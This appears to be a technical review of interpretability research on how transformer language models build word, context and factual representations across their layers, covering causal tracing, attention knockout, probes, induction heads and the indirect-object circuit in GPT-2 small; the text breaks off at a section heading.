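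Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving stored words from an inner lexicon. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the full word, found in about 5% of layers, the share of words the logit lens could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because the similarity to the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold, as they scaled the MLP output from 0 to 4 times its normal size. This is weak evidence, because the effect of a looked-up vector would also grow smoothly if it were scaled after retrieval.

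Information from longer words takes more layers to reach the last piece. In Llama2-7B, the state at the last piece was enough to close 80% of the gap after layer 2 for two-piece words and after layer 6 for six-piece words. Some of the information travels in stages through the pieces in between. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states of all the middle pieces with states from a failed split, the score at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and these layers came about one layer later for each position further right.

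The depth also depends on how the model encodes word order. Among twelve models, the six that rotate vectors inside attention closed 80% of the gap for two-piece words within 1 to 3 layers, while the five that add a learned position vector at the input took 5 to 10. GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that uses learned position vectors, took until layer 7 for two-piece words and layer 17 for four-piece words. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with direct access to relative position can pick out the preceding token in one step, but they haven't tested this.

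In the models with rotary position embeddings, patching the first piece of a two-piece word stopped having much effect by layer 1 or 2, because the last piece had already received its information. In the models with learned position vectors, patching the first piece still had a substantial effect through layers 5 to 8. A patch on the first piece of a name at layer 4 could therefore succeed in GPT-2 XL and fail in Llama 2, even if both models use the name in the same way afterwards.

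All these splits are artificial. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no one-token version for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues applied a Patchscope with a repetition prompt to the state of the last piece. States from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B produced the correct word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's state produced the correct word, so the model may not represent them as units.

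For artificially split words, they instead looked for the nearest entry in the model's table of input vectors. This method found the original word most often around layer 15, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. The two methods peak about ten layers apart in the same model, although part of the gap may come from the different words. A claim that a state "contains the word" at some layer therefore needs to specify how the state was read.

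### From nearby tokens to the wider text

A team at Google DeepMind tested how soon more distant text affects a state. Its hypothesis was that roughly the first 10 to 20% of layers specialize in nearby tokens, and that context from more than about ten tokens back comes in later. The team ran ordinary passages through a model, ran them again with all but the last few tokens cut off, and compared the two states of the same token at each layer:

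$$s^l=\cos\left(x^l_{\text{full}}-\bar x^l,\;\; x^l_{\text{short}}-\bar x^l\right)$$

Here $\bar x^l$ is the average state over all tokens at layer $l$. Without subtracting it, any two states would look alike because all states share a large common component. For example, the vectors (11, 1) and (11, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which drops to 0 after subtracting a mean of (10, 0).

With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the early layers, declined gradually until about layer 10 and then levelled off. It was below 1 even at the start, so the early layers bring in some distant information. The hypothesis therefore holds as a tendency, with no sharp boundary at 10 or 20% of the depth.

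The team also cut everything except the current token, to check whether the early similarity arose only because each layer changes the state too little for lost context to matter much at first. The similarity was then much lower than with five tokens, even after the first layer, so that layer had already added a good deal of information from the neighbouring tokens.

The averages also hide large differences between tokens. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, word fragments had nearly the same state as in the full text. Common words such as "of" and "the" differed more, and punctuation differed the most. The team guesses that the model has to join a fragment to its word before adding information from further back, but can add such information to a comma immediately. Full stops near the start of a text can also become attention sinks, so shortening a text may turn an ordinary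 full stop into one.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that the share of attention each token gives to the 1 to 16 tokens before it was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. They studied models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Positional profiles from 2026 seem to show the opposite. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributes to the prediction through its state at each layer. Their measure, layer conductance, gradually changes the input from zero vectors to the real token vectors and adds up the effects along the way:

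$$C_s^l=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s^l}\cdot\frac{\partial x_s^l}{\partial \alpha}\;d\alpha$$

The fraction $\alpha$ runs from 0 (zero vectors) to 1 (the real input), and $f$ is the score of the predicted token. The first factor is how sensitive that score is to the state at position $s$, and the second is how fast the state changes as $\alpha$ increases. Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word occupied every place in the window.

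In GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two words of the window had about 30 to 40% of the total importance in the early layers, compared with the 20% they would have had under an even split. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer the last word had nearly all the importance. The profiles were almost identical for natural and scrambled text.

These results are compatible with the truncated-context test because conductance measures the contribution of each position, regardless of which words its information came from. If attention carries "Italy" from the third word to the last in layer 12, its contribution counts towards the last position from then on. Recency therefore grows as information moves to the end of the text, and it must be complete after the last layer, when no attention remains. The truncated-context test measures how far back a state's content comes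 from, which can increase at the same time.

The profiles show that earlier positions lost importance gradually in all four models, at a pace that varied with the type of word. Nouns, verbs and other content words had relatively more importance at the start of the window, while function words such as "the" mattered mostly near the end. Because the profiles are averages over ordinary text, they can't show when the transfer ends for a particular question.

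### Meanings and relations between words

Other studies look for particular kinds of content with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a state. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained probes on short texts such as "An apple" and "A church and organ". In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, features of a single object, such as whether it is edible, were easiest to predict from layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects were easiest to predict from layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies, such as seed is to tree as egg is to chicken, from layers 10 to 15. This is the order one would expect if the model builds each kind of content from the one before.

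In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probe accuracy for relations and analogies was highest in layers 12 to 16, dropped sharply, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The same double peak appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in the larger DeepSeek-V2.5. Some of the datasets were small, with 60 word pairs for one relation and 50 base analogies, so the agreement between four experiments is better evidence than any single curve.

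The double peak in the 80-layer model makes comparisons by relative depth uncertain. The 28-layer model has a single peak for relations, at a relative depth of 0.29 to 0.43. This matches the 80-layer model's second peak (0.31 to 0.41), not its first (0.15 to 0.20). By absolute layer number, however, the 28-layer model's peak is closer to the first.

Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after the short text and trained the probes on its last word, "explore". The probes still did considerably better than chance, but their accuracy peaked in deeper layers than before. In the 80-layer model, information about the earlier text became easier to find between the two peaks and was clearest around layer 35. The model may first represent a relation locally, then bring in the wider text and update the relation. Alternatively, two separate sequences of processing may run in parallel. The experiments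 don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Two accounts of the whole depth

Lad and colleagues use evidence of this kind to divide processing into four stages. They started by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes near the first and last layers did the most damage. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

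In Lad and colleagues' account, the model first joins nearby tokens into words and names, then builds features that depend on context. Their evidence includes a probe, most accurate in the middle layers, that decides whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Until about the midpoint, the logit lens shows a very uncertain prediction. The prediction then becomes more definite as more MLP neurons raise the scores of particular tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber them and sharpen the prediction. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can share a layer, and that individual tokens may follow a different course.

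Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose three phases across the layers, which they call mix, compress and refine. In many models, the first token's state becomes extremely large in the middle layers, and they prove that such massive activations force the states into fewer effective directions, which they call compression. In models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters, compression and attention sinks appeared together when the first token's state became this large.

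Suppose a text has 100 positions, and the first state has length 100 while the others have length 1. The squared lengths add up to 10,099, and the first state contributes 10,000 of that, so at least 99% of the total lies along a single direction. The other 99 states can still differ from each other as much as before. Compression in this sense therefore doesn't show that ordinary positions have lost information.

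| Part of the network | Four stages | Mix, compress, refine |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Nearby tokens join into words and names | Broad mixing across positions |
| Middle layers | Features build up from context, then start to favour particular next tokens | Compressed states and limited mixing |
| Late layers | The prediction narrows and unlikely tokens lose score | Attention spreads out again and refines individual tokens |

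The accounts differ most on the middle layers. In the four-stage account, these layers continue to build features from context, and their attention is less local than in earlier layers. In the three-phase account, most attention goes to the first token, so positions exchange little information.

Average attention weights can't distinguish between these two accounts. Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention on nearby tokens declines, but it would decline whether heads read information from further back or put their weight on a sink at the start of the text.

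In the Google DeepMind test, the similarity levelled off after about layer 10, as one would expect if little new context arrived after that. But Bogdan's probes detected increasing information about the buried text in the attention output from roughly layer 16 to layer 35 of 80, which suggests that the last position was still receiving information from much earlier positions.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, also found that context strongly influences the middle layers. They treated the states of successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turns. In Gemma-2-27B, a 46-layer model, the path for natural text was straightest in layers 15 to 25, and much less straight when the tokens were shuffled. The path also straightened as the model read more of a random walk through a grid of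 words, up to 1,024 tokens, and learned which words were neighbours. This shows that the middle states depend on distant context, although some of that context may have arrived in earlier layers.

Most plausibly, mixing between positions in the middle layers is limited on average but can still determine a particular answer. One attention head at one position is enough to move a country's name to the end of a question, even if every other head attends to the first token. Low average mixing is therefore a poor reason to expect a patch on an earlier position to fail in these layers.

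The accounts also differ on the early layers. The three-phase account describes mixing there as broad, while the truncated-context test suggests that it is mostly local. "Broad" may only mean that attention is spread over several tokens, which could all be nearby. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, for instance, describes the early phase by its high attention entropy, which measures how attention is spread across tokens regardless of their distance.

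That 2026 paper found all three phases in an ordinary transformer, but suggests that gated attention, which learns to filter what attention brings in, may reduce the need for a separate compression phase. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* likewise concludes that massive activations and sinks occur together largely because of the design of modern transformers, and have distinct functions. The middle phase may therefore look different in models with other kinds of attention.

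### Why similarity and readability do not show use

Many of these results depend on how similar two states are, or on whether a probe can read something from them. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, show how similarity can mislead. They compared the states of words such as "bank" and "mouse" in pairs of sentences that use them in different senses. They also swapped states between the paired sentences and counted how many of the model's top ten predictions then matched the other sentence's.

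| Model | Layers | Distance between states: early, middle, late | Matching predictions after a swap: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the figures are for words with unrelated meanings. In all three models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more similar, but the logit lens predictions from those states kept growing further apart through the last layer.

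A late state can look almost the same in two contexts and still lead to opposite answers, because the output step can greatly amplify a small difference. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) are only 0.02 apart in cosine distance. Suppose one token's score is 3 times the second coordinate and a rival's is −3 times it. If we compare only these two tokens, the first token's probability is 99.8% in the first state and 0.2% in the second.

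The high match after late swaps is partly expected, because replacing a position's final state always replaces the prediction made there. The results for the middle layers are more informative, because many later layers could still have undone the swap.

Some of the sentences also give the clue to the meaning of "bank" only after the word itself. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the causal mask prevents the state at "bank" from containing information about "river", so the distance for such a pair reflects the different words before "bank" rather than its two meanings. This makes the depth of the peak weaker evidence about when a model settles on a meaning. The mismatch between distance and prediction remains, since it requires only two states that lead to different predictions.

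Deleting information produced a similar mismatch in Llama-3.2-3B. When Scott and colleagues set the states at a single layer to zero, the distance between the two contexts fell by at most about 14% in later layers, while the difference between the predictions fell by at least 95%. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-32B, the two measures fell more closely together, and the researchers found no clear architectural reason why the models differed.

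A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In Bogdan's filler texts, a probe at "explore" could detect whether two objects mentioned at the start were related, although that relation doesn't obviously help predict the next word. Later positions may use this information, or it may be a by-product of other processing.

Showing that a model uses the content a probe or lens has found requires intervening on that content. Kaplan and colleagues did this with questions about capitals, splitting each country's name into two tokens. Llama2-7B answered 88% correctly. When they removed the MLP outputs that the logit lens matched to the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random outputs lowered it to 74%, so about 33 of the 47 points lost were specific to the matched outputs.

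## How a stored fact reaches the last position

To continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to combine a subject (the Eiffel Tower) with a relation (the city it is in) and produce an attribute (Paris). "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's parameters. The standard account comes from two studies of GPT models in 2022 and 2023. In it, MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about the tower to the state at the end of its name, and attention in higher layers brings the relevant fact to the last position. Later studies support this outline in most models, but their findings differ on the role of attention in the early layers and on how late the answer forms.

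### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state from the clean run then raised that probability most at two sites. The late site is the last position in the upper layers, as expected. The early site, a new discovery, is the subject's last token, where restoration had the strongest effect at layer 15.

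The same method gives a similar result for one prompt, "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.93, and adding noise to "Eiffel" lowered this to about 0.1. Restoring the state at the end of "Eiffel" raised the probability most around layers 10 to 20. Restoring the state at the last position was effective from about layer 30 onwards, so by then much of the information needed to predict "Paris" had reached that position.

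Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the answer's probability, in a window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last position, attention mattered more, and restoring its outputs in a window centred on layer 32 raised the answer's probability to 16.5%.

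In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject but held the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no similar difference. A low-layer state therefore helps mainly because the MLPs above it process it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies the sum of those properties to the last token. They built a weight-editing method on this idea.

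The early site is sometimes before the last token of the name. For "Windows Media Player", "Windows" was the decisive token, and the model's answer for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters didn't depend on "Electric". A patch on the last token of such a name could fail at every layer because the model uses an earlier token.

### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers in which information from the subject and the relation reaches the last position. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

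Cutting the last position off from the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%. Cutting it off from the subject caused a larger drop, up to 60%, and did so in higher layers. The last position thus receives information about the relation ("is in the city of") before information about the tower. The subject's information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject was at the start of the prompt or later.

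Most of the subject's information came from its last token. GPT-2 XL usually still made the same prediction when the last position could attend to only that token of the subject. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when the last position could attend to only one of the subject's other tokens.

Further patching suggests that this order arises because the subject needs many layers of processing before it is useful, while the relation words need little. Geva and colleagues replaced the states that attention reads in higher layers with states from much lower ones. The model still did reasonably well when the relation words' states came from after the first layer, but using early states for the subject reduced its success at extracting the answer by up to half.

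### How the subject gains attributes

To see what this processing adds, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, $T$. They compared these with a set $A_s$ of uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, about 1,100 words per subject:

$$\text{attributes rate}=\frac{|T\cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

The rate is the share of the 50 tokens that are in the Wikipedia set, so 20 matching tokens give a rate of 40%. The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject token, far above the rate at other positions. The average of the subject's input vectors had a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL at layer 25 included "Jr" and "Sr", and by layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

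Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Part of the rise through the layers could come from states becoming easier to decode with the lens. This doesn't affect the comparison between MLPs and attention, because both tests measured the rate at the same layer.

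### How attention picks one attribute

An enriched state suggests many attributes, but only one answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens again to check whether the answer was the top token in what attention added at the last position. They call each match an extraction event. In GPT-2 XL, at least one layer's attention produced such an event for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. These events happened in the same layers where blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most.

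Extraction depends on both the subject and the relation. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from reading the subject, the share of GPT-2 XL prompts with an extraction event fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. Blocking it from reading the other words instead lowered the share to 31.5%.

Attention also does more than pass on the top-ranked word in the subject's state. During extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that state, but first in the output of attention. In 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's value and output matrices linked a token of the subject to the answer. One head in layer 37, for example, links "iPod" to "Apple". Attention parameters therefore seem to store part of some facts, whereas Meng and colleagues had described attention as only copying. The evidence is approximate because Geva and colleagues tested the matrices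 on input vectors, while a head in the running model receives the subject's enriched state.

### What holds in other models

The late transfer from the subject also appears in newer models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* compared GPT-2 with several Mamba models, which use a running memory in place of attention, on 672 prompts that all of them answered correctly. It also tested three variants of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. In every family, the answer depended on information flowing directly from the subject to the last position in the later middle layers, at roughly 70% of the depth in the Mamba models.

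The timing of the relation varies more. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in very early layers, and Mamba models in late ones. The study doesn't list an early relation step among the features common to GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, so the evidence for this step comes mainly from GPT-2 and GPT-J. The study also found, strangely, that blocking Mamba-1's last position from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. A change in probability after knockout can therefore reflect a side effect of the block as well as lost information.

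In Llama-3-8B, attention's transfer of information from the subject to the last position is strongest in the middle layers, according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). This was true for correct answers and for wrong answers that drew on knowledge of the subject. The flow was weaker for wrong answers that relied little on the subject. A strong flow therefore indicates that the model is using what it has learned about the subject, not that the answer is right.

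The early site is also common across models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in all the language models it tested. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found them in four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens and let each position attend to tokens on both sides. In those two models, every token of the name can attend to the whole name, but the early MLP site was still at the name's last token.

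Studies disagree mainly about the role of early attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 100 facts each. In the GPT models and most Llama models, early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, early attention at that token also had a large effect, in some models larger than that of the MLPs. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

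Other results from Choe and colleagues make this doubtful. They restored a clean state, then put back the noisy output of one component in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, putting back the noisy MLP output removed about 84% of the benefit of restoration, but putting back the noisy attention output removed only 8%. They suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. When they set attention outputs to zero across five layers at a time, Qwen models showed a large drop.

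All these results would also make sense if early attention assembles the name, as it does for split words, and the MLPs then look up the facts. Zeroing early attention at "Tower" would then remove "Eiffel" before any MLP could use it. But a restored state already contains the whole name, so corrupting attention after that point would do little. Results from LLaDA-8B also support this explanation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored one component at a time and found a large effect, about 0.23, only for attention in the first layer. No single MLP exceeded about 0.03. The paper interprets this as early MLPs retrieving facts using what this attention layer writes at the subject. This interpretation doesn't explain why Qwen models rely on early attention more visibly than most Llama models do.

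### More than one route to a fact

If each layer contributes only a little, some layers may be unnecessary. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first copied the name's state after some layer into every higher layer, so that the name received no further processing. If the model still answered "German", the name's state at that layer was already sufficient for the answer. For most facts, the earliest such layer was among the early to middle layers, well before the layers where knockout studies find that the last position takes information from the subject.

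Hochman and colleagues then searched for the fewest processing steps that still gave the right answer. They made the name's state skip as many layers as possible, and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt with "Bill Gates" in place of "Angela Merkel". Anything that later positions read from those layers would therefore favour "English". In their illustrative example, layers 4 and 8 are enough to get "German".

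For most facts, the model needed several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one longer alternative path through deeper layers. Such backup paths could explain why removing one layer often does little damage. The search shows which layers can produce the answer when the others supply the wrong person's states, but an undisturbed model may use more layers. A layer that receives a state from several layers below is also processing input it would not normally receive.

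### Memorized phrases arrive earlier than facts

The depth of the transfer depends on what the model has to recall. An informal experiment with GPT-2 XL traced about 40 prompts, some of which required the model to recall a fact and others only to complete a common phrase. The experiment added noise to a single token in each prompt, then found the layers at which restoring that token stopped helping and restoring the last position began to help.

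| Type of prompt | Example | Approximate layers of transfer, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized string | ".co." → "uk" | 7 to 13 |
| Memorized English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | 15 to 22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | 25 to 35 |

Memorized phrases transferred to the last position around layers 10 to 15, and facts around layer 30. The figure for facts is consistent with the attention peak near layer 32 that Meng and colleagues found with a much larger set of prompts. Memorized phrases probably transfer earlier because they need little processing before the last position can use them, while facts can transfer only after the model has enriched the subject's representation. Given these figures, patching the earlier token at layer 20 would be too late to change "uk" but could still change "Cardiff".

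The memorized phrases were also easier for the model to complete, and they usually had fewer tokens between the noised token and the end. This distance made little difference in the few prompts where the experiment varied it. An effect of ease is harder to rule out, because memorized phrases are nearly always easy to complete.

Tokens within a single answer can emerge at different depths. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each token of an answer ranks highly. In an answer such as "New York City", the first token reached a high rank at a later layer than the second and third. By the time the model predicts "York", "New" is already part of the text, which narrows the choice considerably.

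### Why an answer may be readable only at the end

A result from 2026 seems to contradict the picture of a transfer in the middle or later middle layers. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, applied the logit lens to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each correct answer $a$, Gao recorded the first layer at which its first token entered the ten most likely tokens:

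$$L(a)=\min\{\,l:\ \text{rank}^{\,l}(a)\le 10\,\}$$

If the answer never entered the top ten at an intermediate layer, Gao set $L(a)$ to the last layer. Across five model families, this happened for 26.8% to 93.4% of correct answers. (The lowest figure comes from a subset of 200 questions, and the table uses the full set.)

| Model | Layers | Correct answers never in the top ten at an intermediate layer | Average $L(a)$ |
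|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 |

Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly in the final layers. But the measure counts an answer as late even if it never enters the top ten in the model's actual output. This is probably common, because Qwen2.5-7B preferred the correct option on only 22% of the questions. Gao recognizes the problem in a sentiment classification control task. Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B scored 100% "late" on it, and Gao excluded them because they can't do the task. The same objection applies to any factual question that a model can't answer.

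The control task does show that the lens can find some answers early, since only 0.5% of sentiment answers in Qwen2.5-7B stayed out of the top ten until the end. But a sentiment task has very few possible answers, and Gupta and colleagues found that models move all the valid options into the top ranks within roughly the first half of their layers. So the right label can be in the top ten long before the model has chosen it.

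The answer to a factual question is ranked against the whole vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third of its final predictions. Suppose attention at layer 20 of a 32-layer model moves "Paris" from 5,000th place to 40th, and later MLPs lift it to first. The information from the subject arrived at layer 20, but Gao's measure would place the answer much later. A looser threshold reduces this delay only partly, since 64.7% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B stayed outside even the top 100.

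The information may also be present in a form that doesn't name the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a model can rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. In an example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant processing only in the last three layers, 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3. The model already had parts of the answer at layer 5, where one MLP unit decoded to "opposite" and attention was reading the superlative form from "best". Even with the tuned lens, "worst" itself ranked first only in the last three layers.

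Gao also found almost the same share of late answers, 85.7%, with a tuned lens on Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it less likely that the result came from the logit lens decoding the middle layers poorly. However, a tuned lens also tests for the final word, so it can miss a state that contains the parts of an answer but not yet the answer.

Knockout gives more direct evidence of when the subject's information reaches the last position. In Llama 3 and Mistral, two of the families that Gao tested, blocking the route from the subject to the last position in the later middle layers did considerable harm. It would have done little harm if the information arrived only in the final layer. The absence of "Paris" from the top ten at layer 25 of such a model is therefore not a good reason to expect that a patch on "Tower" will still work there.

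## How information stated in the prompt is retrieved

When a prompt tells a story set in Valencia and then asks for the city, the model has to find and copy an earlier word rather than recall a fact. The state at "Valencia" represents that word from the start, so the main problem is determining, at the last position, which earlier position to read. In most tasks researchers have tested, the last position first receives a representation of what the prompt asks for, and then reads the answer in higher layers.

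### Induction heads

The smallest known mechanism of this kind continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again, the model predicts "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The lower head copies information about each token into the next position, so the state at "Potter" records that "Harry" came before it. The upper head, called the induction head, acts at the second "Harry". It attends to "Potter" because the state there records a preceding "Harry", and it raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

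The two steps can't happen in the same layer, because the key at "Potter" comes from the state that enters the induction head's layer. Let $x_H$ and $x_P$ be the input vectors of "Harry" and "Potter", and let $C$ be the matrix with which the lower head copies. Leaving out everything else in the states, the attention score before scaling is

$$q\cdot k=\left(W_Q\,x_H\right)\cdot\left(W_K\,(x_P+C\,x_H)\right)$$

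Only the term with $C\,x_H$ identifies "Potter" as the word after "Harry". Suppose this term contributes 5 to the scaled score for "Potter", and the other 99 positions score 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, "Potter" gets 148/(148 + 99), or 60% of the attention, compared with 1% without the lower head.

The mechanism also implies that a patch replacing the state at the first "Harry" with one for "Beatrix" changes the record at "Potter" only if it is applied before the lower head's layer. A later patch leaves the record intact, so the induction head still finds "Potter".

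Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two or more layers, but not in models with one. They suggest that looser versions, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as the text gets longer. In the 34 models they studied, in-context learning rose sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. Removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text length.

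*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Artificial sequences leave few other ways to predict the next token, so this result probably overstates how much ordinary text depends on these heads.

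### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

A longer chain of heads completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. (A more recent study of the same task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports an accuracy of 79.7%, perhaps because it requires more than beating the other name.)

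Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes the output of one head only along its direct route to a chosen later component and holds the other heads fixed. They worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads in seven groups. They number layers from zero.

| Group of heads | Layers (0 to 11) | Where the heads act | What they mainly read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0, 3 | Second "John" | First "John" |
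| Previous token | 2, 4 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5, 6 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | Last position | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9, 10 | Last position | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10, 11 | Last position | "Mary", whose score they lower |
| Backup name mover | 9, 10, 11 | Last position | Varies, mostly the names |

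By layer 6, the state at the second "John" encodes that the name occurred earlier and where. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the last position in layers 7 and 8. There it changes the queries of the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10, so these heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

What arrives in layers 7 and 8 is mostly a pointer to a place in the text. Wang and colleagues separated the pointer from the name itself by replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered prompts. In some of these, the names in the opening clause had swapped places, while in others unrelated names took their place. The difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John" then came close to

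$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the pointer is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the identity of the repeated name and is 0 if that name is unrelated. Reversing only the pointer gives −1.32 by this formula, and the measured difference was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The pointer seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since taking it from prompts with a longer opening changed nothing. The effect of such a patch therefore depends on the order of the names in the receiving prompt. If a researcher moves the pointer into a prompt that lists the names the other way round, it points to the wrong one.

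If the model works by detecting repetition, as this account holds, a second mention of "Mary" should make it prefer "John" more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did raise the share of prompts where the model preferred "John", from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

The list of heads is less complete than the table suggests. Removing all three name movers lowered the score difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The circuit of 26 heads alone reproduced 87% of the full model's score difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The order of the main steps is better established than which heads belong to each group.

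### Moving a request from one prompt to another

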